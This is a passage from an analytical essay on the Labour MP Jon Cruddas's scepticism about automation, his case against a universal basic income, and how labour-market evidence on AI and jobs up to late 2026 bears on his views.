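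This would quite likely mean more automation. Cruddas wants output per hour to rise, and unless sales rise as fast, employers will need fewer hours. Bargaining can determine who gets the gains and how quickly change comes, but he doesn't explain why it would keep the number of jobs from falling. British experience is little help. He mentions worker directors at British Steel and the Post Office, and a 1977 committee on industrial democracy that split, but he has to look abroad for more extensive examples.

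His proposals were also less distinctive than his attacks on the Corbynite left suggest. Prospect's reviewer noted that Labour under Corbyn had backed reserving a third of board seats for elected worker directors. Cruddas conceded much of this to Pitts, calling the interest in economic democracy a "really rich seam within Corbynism".

Don Flynn raised a bigger difficulty in his review of the book in Chartist. As Cruddas summarised it, Flynn thought Cruddas understood capitalism too narrowly because he looked at it from the Dagenham shop floor. Cruddas accepted that he had paid too little attention to the global changes shaping work, but said the left had to rethink labour first. The omission probably weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. According to the Principus notes, in his own account of Dagenham a management directed from Michigan broke the power of the shop stewards. A worker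 director in Essex or east London has limited influence over a company that can build its cars in another country. When Pitts put a related point to him, Cruddas suggested international trade unionism and treaty obligations, and admitted that the plan was ambitious.

By 2023 Cruddas was also asking for limits on surveillance at work and for a national council to consider, among other things, "constraints on technological change". He didn't say which technologies he would constrain, or how.

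### Dignity, and the case against a basic income

In the 2023 lecture Cruddas based the meaning of work on Catholic social teaching. He quoted John Paul II's 1981 encyclical on human work, in which the pope taught that a person becomes "more of a human being" by working. Dignity in this sense is more than salary or rank, and people recognise it most easily when someone violates it. Cruddas therefore wanted politicians to ask what a technology does to people before asking what it adds to the economy. John Paul II also warned in the encyclical of machines that deprive workers of their jobs, so it gives Cruddas no reason to take job losses lightly.

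The book seems less solemn about work. The Principus notes describe a public discussion that the philosopher Michael Sandel led in Dagenham in 2017. Cruddas concluded from it that people have complicated feelings about their jobs, which can bring both hope and humiliation.

Phipps thought this still left out too much. He wrote that Cruddas bases our humanity on labour "and little more", whereas Marx had hoped for a fuller life. He also argued that jobs are now often too fragmented and short-lived to hold a community together. Cruddas doesn't seem to have replied to Phipps directly. The lecture contains a partial answer, since Cruddas describes dignity as an intrinsic human worth and wants the debate about work to include voluntary activity. But if people can find purpose outside a job, it becomes harder to object to paying them an income that doesn't depend on having a job.

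Cruddas and Kibasi objected to a universal basic income in Prospect in June 2016, just after Swiss voters rejected one by 77% to 23%. They called it an "ideology of idleness". They wrote that it would discourage work, cost too much, entrench inequality and set off a poisonous argument about whether immigrants should qualify. They cited William Beveridge, who in 1942 had listed idleness as an evil separate from want. They doubted that people with a free income would spend their time clearing canals, and worried that the right would use the payment as an excuse to abandon everyone who lived on it.

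Stewart Lansley and Howard Reed replied the next month in Prospect's *There's no mistake* (2016) that none of these assertions came with evidence. Their report for the think tank Compass, which Cruddas and Kibasi had mentioned, proposed a more modest payment of about £71 a week, with most existing benefits left in place. They estimated that this would cut child poverty by 45% at a net cost of about £8 billion a year. It would also strengthen workers' bargaining power by giving them some income to fall back on.

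Lansley and Reed had the stronger argument on cost, since the essay had treated a basic income as a replacement for all benefits. They also had the stronger argument on idleness, since hardly anyone could give up work on £71 a week. Such a small payment probably wouldn't do much for bargaining power either. Cruddas later described basic income as tax credits on an "epic industrialised scale", but tax credits for low-paid workers depend on having a job. A basic income doesn't, so it would at least make a bad job slightly easier to refuse.

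Hester and Stronge also object that critics reduce post-work politics to automation plus a basic income and overlook its central demand, a shorter working week. They treat a basic income as a source of leverage that would exist alongside paid work for the foreseeable future. Cruddas's arguments about dignity are compatible with a four-day week in a decent job, and unions could bargain for one.

By 2021 Cruddas had softened, telling Pitts that basic income was a "big powerful idea" with brilliant arguments on both sides, and that his concern was the motives of its promoters. According to the Principus notes, the book's position is that if technology were destiny, we might all support a basic income, but the case for it is weaker if politics can create good and rewarding work. Mason answered that dignified jobs will survive but "there will not be enough of them", though neither he nor Cruddas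 gave a figure.

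## His scepticism after generative AI, to December 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two years after Cruddas spoke in the Westminster Hall debate, so every study he relied on there predates it. He hasn't publicly revisited those studies. Since 2025 he has talked less about the forecasts and more about what the government fails to do.

In September 2025, in *From Crisis to Meaning*, a London lecture on religion and politics, Cruddas listed "a workless future" among the big issues of the time, along with transhumanism. He was arguing that a government without a guiding philosophy can't respond to problems on this scale. The phrase doesn't show that he had accepted the forecasts, since he gave no number or date, and one can think a workless future worth preparing for without expecting it. Later in the lecture he repeated that "Technology is not destiny", and complained that a government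 apparently "captivated by the tech billionaires" was doing very little to shape it.

Even so, his emphasis had changed. In Chartist he had seen very little evidence that the robots were coming, but he now spoke of "epochal technological change".

He was more specific the following April in *Making Sense of Labour’s Employment Rights Agenda* (Cruddas, 2026). He welcomed much of the new Employment Rights Act but found "very little on automation and the future of work" in the government's programme. He wanted a commission on "work futures" at the centre of government, with unions and employers as members. He also linked the ministers who admire AI to New Labour's knowledge economy, and accused Tony Blair of a "personal and political obsession with AI". The connection is real, but Blair could be obsessed with AI and still be right about it, and Cruddas didn't discuss what the technology can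 do.

Despite the charge of inaction, ministers have set up an AI and the Future of Work Unit that includes people from business and the unions, according to an article in Left Foot Forward. The unit is fairly close to the commission Cruddas asked for, but its job is to gather evidence and help workers adapt, and he would presumably want it to have more power.

In May 2026 he contributed a historical chapter to *The Dignity of Workers in the 21st Century* (Friel, Cruddas and colleagues, 2026), a collection from the Catholic charity network Caritas. In it he mentions technological change in general terms, but not AI, and makes no forecast about jobs. In the collection's introduction, Raymond Friel, the network's chief executive, proposes ten guiding principles, one of which is that AI "should not be seen as a way to replace human beings". These principles aren't evidence of Cruddas's own views,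 though he would probably agree with most of them.

His main example in the chapter is the London dock strike of 1889, in which about 100,000 workers stopped the port for five weeks. Cardinal Manning helped negotiate a settlement that gave them a 20% pay rise and minimum hours, and curbed casual hiring. The strike is a good example of workers changing the terms of their work, but it is weaker evidence that they can keep their jobs. When shipping containers reached the same docks in the twentieth century, strong unions won compensation for the dockers, but most of the jobs were lost.

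Cruddas doesn't appear to have made any further public statement about AI and jobs between then and early December 2026.

### How the old scores have fared

The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) is the broadest check so far of automation scores against later employment, covering 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. It tests the OECD's own scores, which put 14% of jobs at high risk, rather than the Oxford scores.

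Employment grew in every country, and countries with more jobs at risk did no worse than the others. Within countries, however, employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the 38 occupations the OECD ranked, and by 18% in the safer half. The risk scores were therefore a rough guide to where jobs would grow slowly, although the OECD published them in 2018, when most of the period was already over.

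The forecasts were unreliable for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest share of jobs at risk, about 50%, but the second-fastest growth of any occupation. The "other clerical support workers" category shrank by 13.5%.

The OECD also looked at people with little education, the group Arntz and colleagues had expected to be hit hardest. In 2012, 74% of them worked in the half of occupations at higher risk of automation, against 13% of the highly educated. Their employment rate kept pace with everyone else's, but largely because there were fewer of them, as better-educated young people replaced older workers. This gives some support to Cruddas's doubts about mass job loss, but it is less reassuring for a middle-aged machine operator in Dagenham, who doesn't gain the education that younger workers have.

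American data give the sceptics more support. In 2022 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published an article on 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had cited as vulnerable. Total employment in these occupations grew by 7.5% between 2008 and 2018, slightly more than the 6.6% growth in all US employment. At the start of the decade, the Bureau had projected that it would grow by 7.8%.

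Within that total, the number of telemarketers fell by 51% and the number of cashiers rose by 3%, though Frey and Osborne had rated both as high risk. The article also treats the 47% as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear within 20 years, which Frey and Osborne had not predicted. The Bureau's figures are therefore stronger evidence against newspaper accounts of the study than against the study itself.

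Counting jobs can also miss harm, since a worker may lose one job and find a worse one. *AI exposure predicts unemployment risk* (2023) used unemployment insurance records for each US state from 2010 to 2020 to test several sets of scores, including Frey and Osborne's. No single set predicted which occupations' workers would become unemployed, though a combination of them did considerably better. This is probably the most damaging result for Frey and Osborne's scores, and Cruddas could cite it. But the data end in 2020, well before the end of the period Frey and Osborne's forecast covered.

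### Young workers and everyone else

Research on generative AI seems at first to conflict. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied the records of ADP, a large American payroll company. After allowing for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, they found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work since late 2022. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew.

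In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no significant effect on either, and their estimates ruled out an average change of more than 1%.

Some evidence even points against mass job loss. The Spectator's *The surprising truth about AI and jobs* (2026) cites a European Central Bank study of 5,000 eurozone firms, in which those that adopted AI were 4% more likely to hire.

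These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the researchers measured different things. If a tenth of an occupation's workers are under 26 and their employment falls by 13%, the occupation loses about 1% of its jobs, which is easy to miss among normal fluctuations. A survey of people in work will also largely miss graduates whom nobody hired. The Danish surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when the models were much weaker.

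The European result may not show that AI leads firms to hire, because firms that are doing well can afford both to try new technology and to take on staff. Total employment could also fall even while every adopter grows, if adopters win customers from competitors that then shrink.

The British evidence tends to support the Stanford result. Bouke Klein Teeselink of King's College London found in *Generative AI and Labor Market Outcomes* (2025) that firms whose staff did highly exposed work cut employment by 4.5% relative to other firms after ChatGPT's release, and junior posts by 5.8%. In July 2026 the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW) reported that a London taskforce on AI and jobs had concluded that entry-level and support roles in the capital were narrowing fastest, most sharply in finance and law.

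It is hard to know how much of this AI caused. Cruddas mentions two other possible causes in his April article, though in a different context. The government had raised the minimum wage for younger workers by more than 10%, and its first budget had increased employers' national insurance charges. Both make school leavers more expensive to hire. The causes may also combine, because higher labour costs give employers more reason to try AI, as Cruddas's own example of the car washes suggests. Higher minimum wages are less likely to explain a fall in junior posts at law firms and banks, because most of those posts pay well above the minimum.

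The government's position is close to the one Cruddas held in 2020. On 16 November 2026 Andrew Western, replying for the Department for Work and Pensions in UK Parliament's *Employment* (2026), said there is "little evidence that employers are replacing workers with AI today". He added that the government was watching for future effects and had given £23 million to a new AI Economics Institute to study them. Cruddas had criticised an earlier government, before Andy Burnham became leader that summer. Ali (2026), in *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham’s biggest priorities*, had urged Burnham to take the subject more seriously.

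Western's statement may be true without addressing the problem the MP Catherine Fookes had asked about, which was entry-level openings. An employer can stop recruiting trainees without replacing existing staff or making anyone redundant, so the loss would show up only as fewer vacancies.

In a survey that the think tank IPPR published in May 2026, one in 25 workers said they had lost a job to AI, which would be more than a million people across the British workforce. That figure should be treated with caution, because employees rarely know exactly why a firm let them go, and a manager may think AI sounds more respectable than poor sales as a reason. But even if three-quarters of those workers are wrong, some 300,000 people would have lost a job to AI, which is hard to describe as "little evidence".

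### What AI can do now

In 2020 Cruddas was objecting to forecasts about machines that could not yet hold a conversation. In *Automation Anxiety*, Susskind (2025) lists what has changed, including systems that make medical diagnoses, draft legal contracts, design buildings and compose music. Several of these tasks require the creative and social abilities that Frey and Osborne had treated as bottlenecks to automation. In 2013 they estimated a 4% probability of automation for application software developers and about the same for lawyers. AI now writes software, and young developers are among the workers whose employment fell in the American payroll data.

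The Oxford researchers underestimated what machines would do in much professional work, and anyone who used their list in 2013 to choose a safe career might have picked programming. Cruddas didn't consider that the 47% could be wrong in this way; he thought the researchers had probably exaggerated what machines would do.

Frey and Osborne revised their view in *Generative AI and the Future of Work* (2023). They argued that language models had made it possible to automate many social tasks done through a screen, but that dealing with someone in person remained hard to automate. They also expected the tools to let less skilled people do passable work, so that some professionals would keep their jobs but face more competition and lower pay. Cruddas, who cares about the quality of jobs, might find that prospect as worrying as unemployment.

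AI has improved very fast since then. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it found that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. That rate is about a tenfold increase each year, and if it continued, models would complete tasks of nearly seven working weeks by the end of 2027.

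Most forecasters underestimated recent progress in AI. The writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with the results in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). AI experts had expected too little progress, and superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate prediction, had expected even less. Only the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. One of Cruddas's better arguments in 2020, taken from the Cardiff review, was that forecasts rely on technical experts who overrate new technology, but those experts have recently underrated what the models can do.

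None of this makes the number of "jobs at risk" a count of redundancies. METR's tasks have clear instructions and mostly checkable answers, and someone still has to catch the errors of a model that succeeds half the time. An expert who underestimates a model may still overestimate how quickly a county council will reorganise its offices around it. But the gap between what is technically possible and what employers have done is much wider than in 2020, so a low count of lost jobs is now weaker evidence about the next few years than it would have been then.

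In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *AI and the future of work* (Duffy, Simperl and Cohen, 2026) reports a British survey in which nearly six in ten people agreed. Amodei's prediction deserves some suspicion because he sells AI, and the word "could" makes it harder to prove wrong. But it specifies which jobs are at risk and gives a timeline, which Cruddas had complained in 2020 that the studies lacked. Cruddas hasn't responded to the prediction publicly.

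### Who decides how employers use AI

Cruddas's other claim, that institutions decide how technology is used, doesn't depend on the machines being weak. A law can require a human doctor to sign off a diagnosis however good the software is. Cruddas could also accept large estimates of jobs at risk, such as IPPR's, without accepting technological determinism. In 2024 IPPR's *Up to 8 million UK jobs at risk from AI* found that generative AI could already affect 11% of tasks, and 59% if companies built it more deeply into their systems. Its scenarios ranged from heavy job losses to large gains in wages, depending on what government, employers and unions did.

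Better machines still leave room for political choice about automation, but they make refusing it more expensive. If software does a clerk's work badly, a union that blocks it costs the employer very little. If it does the work well for a hundredth of the wage, the employer has a strong reason to fight the union or move the work abroad, and competitors elsewhere may not have to bargain at all.

About half of the British workers in the 2026 IPPR survey had no say over how their employer used AI. Paul Nowak, the general secretary of the TUC, responded that AI must be "designed, governed and negotiated by and for workers". His demand resembles Cruddas's argument in *The Dignity of Labour*.

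The bargaining Cruddas has in mind starts when management introduces a machine, but workers often start using chatbots on their own. *AI and jobs interview with David Autor* (2026), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, excerpts an interview in which the labour economist estimates that at least half of workers already use AI in their jobs, many without their employer's knowledge. A shop steward could still negotiate over monitoring, staffing and who gets the time saved, but it would be harder to negotiate over whether to adopt AI at all when members already have it on their phones.

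A further difficulty is that legislation is slow, as Cruddas's own history of the Employment Rights Act shows. Labour launched the campaign behind it in the summer of 2021 and published the bill in October 2024. In April 2026 Cruddas wrote that a central promise, a single legal status for all workers, was still out for consultation and unlikely to survive. Between March 2025 and November 2026, METR's measure of the length of task AI can complete rose from about an hour of human work to about a day. Parliament acted faster on furlough during the pandemic, but only because everyone could see the emergency.

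The national measures that Western listed in November are mostly about training and research. The government aims to improve the AI skills of 10 million workers by 2030, and expects data centres that receive its help to offer apprenticeships. Western did not mention collective bargaining or worker directors in the answer. London has gone a little further. According to IFOW, the mayor has backed an "AI at Work Partnership" to redesign jobs collaboratively instead of simply automating them, and an early-warning system to track changes in the labour market.

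By April 2026 Lord Stockwood, the investment minister, had suggested a universal basic income to cushion job losses from AI, The Spectator reported. Cruddas and Kibasi had attacked that idea ten years earlier, when its keenest supporters were on the post-work left. Susskind (2026), in a lecture on AI and work, warned that people who lose work could lose their sense of direction as well as their income, and that the large technology companies were gaining too much political power. A basic income would help with the lost income. Cruddas has spent more time than most politicians on the other two problems, but his proposals for them assume that most people will still have an employer to bargain with.
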